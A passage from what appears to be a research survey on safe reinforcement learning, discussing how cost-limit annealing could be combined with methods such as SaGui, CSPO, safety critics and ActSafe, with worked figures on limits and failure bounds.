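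RiverGrid would suit the missing comparison because it needs little compute, and fixed schedules helped on one of its maps and hurt on the other. On the map with a dry path round the river, a curriculum that starts with low-cost tasks should favour goals along that path, so it might work on both maps.

SaGui seems the most natural method to combine with annealing. The guide trains where violations are tolerable, so the designer could start it under a loose limit and tighten the limit before using the guide to train a student. The student would then work under the real limit from its first episode, and the loose stage would take place where it couldn't hurt anyone. This would help only if guides have trouble learning under a strict limit, and the ones Yang and colleagues trained apparently didn't.

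CSPO's correction would also work with a schedule, since it needs only the current limit. If α were set automatically, it would depend heavily on the size of each drop in the limit. If the limit fell from 100 to 25 in one step, an agent with a cost of 100 would exceed the new limit by 75, or three times its value, and α would jump to its maximum of 1. If the limit fell by 0.24 at a time, as in a linear schedule over 9,500 episodes, α would stay below 0.01 for an agent whose cost fell as fast as the limit. The correction would then mostly be a safeguard for agents whose costs fell more slowly.

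Combining annealing with a task curriculum is harder to justify, because both let an untrained agent practice within its current cost limit, and the curriculum does so without permitting more harm. Koprulu and colleagues mention an earlier system for real-time bidding whose curriculum relaxes the cost constraint, so the two can be combined. A designer might still loosen the limit if even the easiest available task were too dangerous for an untrained agent.

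Bharadhwaj and colleagues link safety critics to annealing theoretically. They prove that total failures grow only with the square root of the amount of training if the permitted failure probability χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts rounds of training. For example, a limit of 1/√t allows a failure probability of 100% in the first episode, 10% at episode 100 and 1% at episode 10,000. Over 10,000 episodes, it permits about 200 failures. Training for ten times as long would permit only about 630.

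Here the tightening is meant to cap the total harm, and the theorem does not show that a loose start helps the agent learn. The theorem also assumes that the critic overestimates danger by enough, which the researchers acknowledge isn't true early in training, when the schedule is loosest. Their experiments used fixed values of χ, so the schedule remains untested.

ActSafe is the hardest of these methods to combine with annealing, because its guarantee holds only for the limit it is given. If the designer raised that limit to 100 at the start, the algorithm would accept policies that cost up to 100 and would no longer guarantee a cost within 25. This might be acceptable in a simulator, but the designer would have much less need for ActSafe there.
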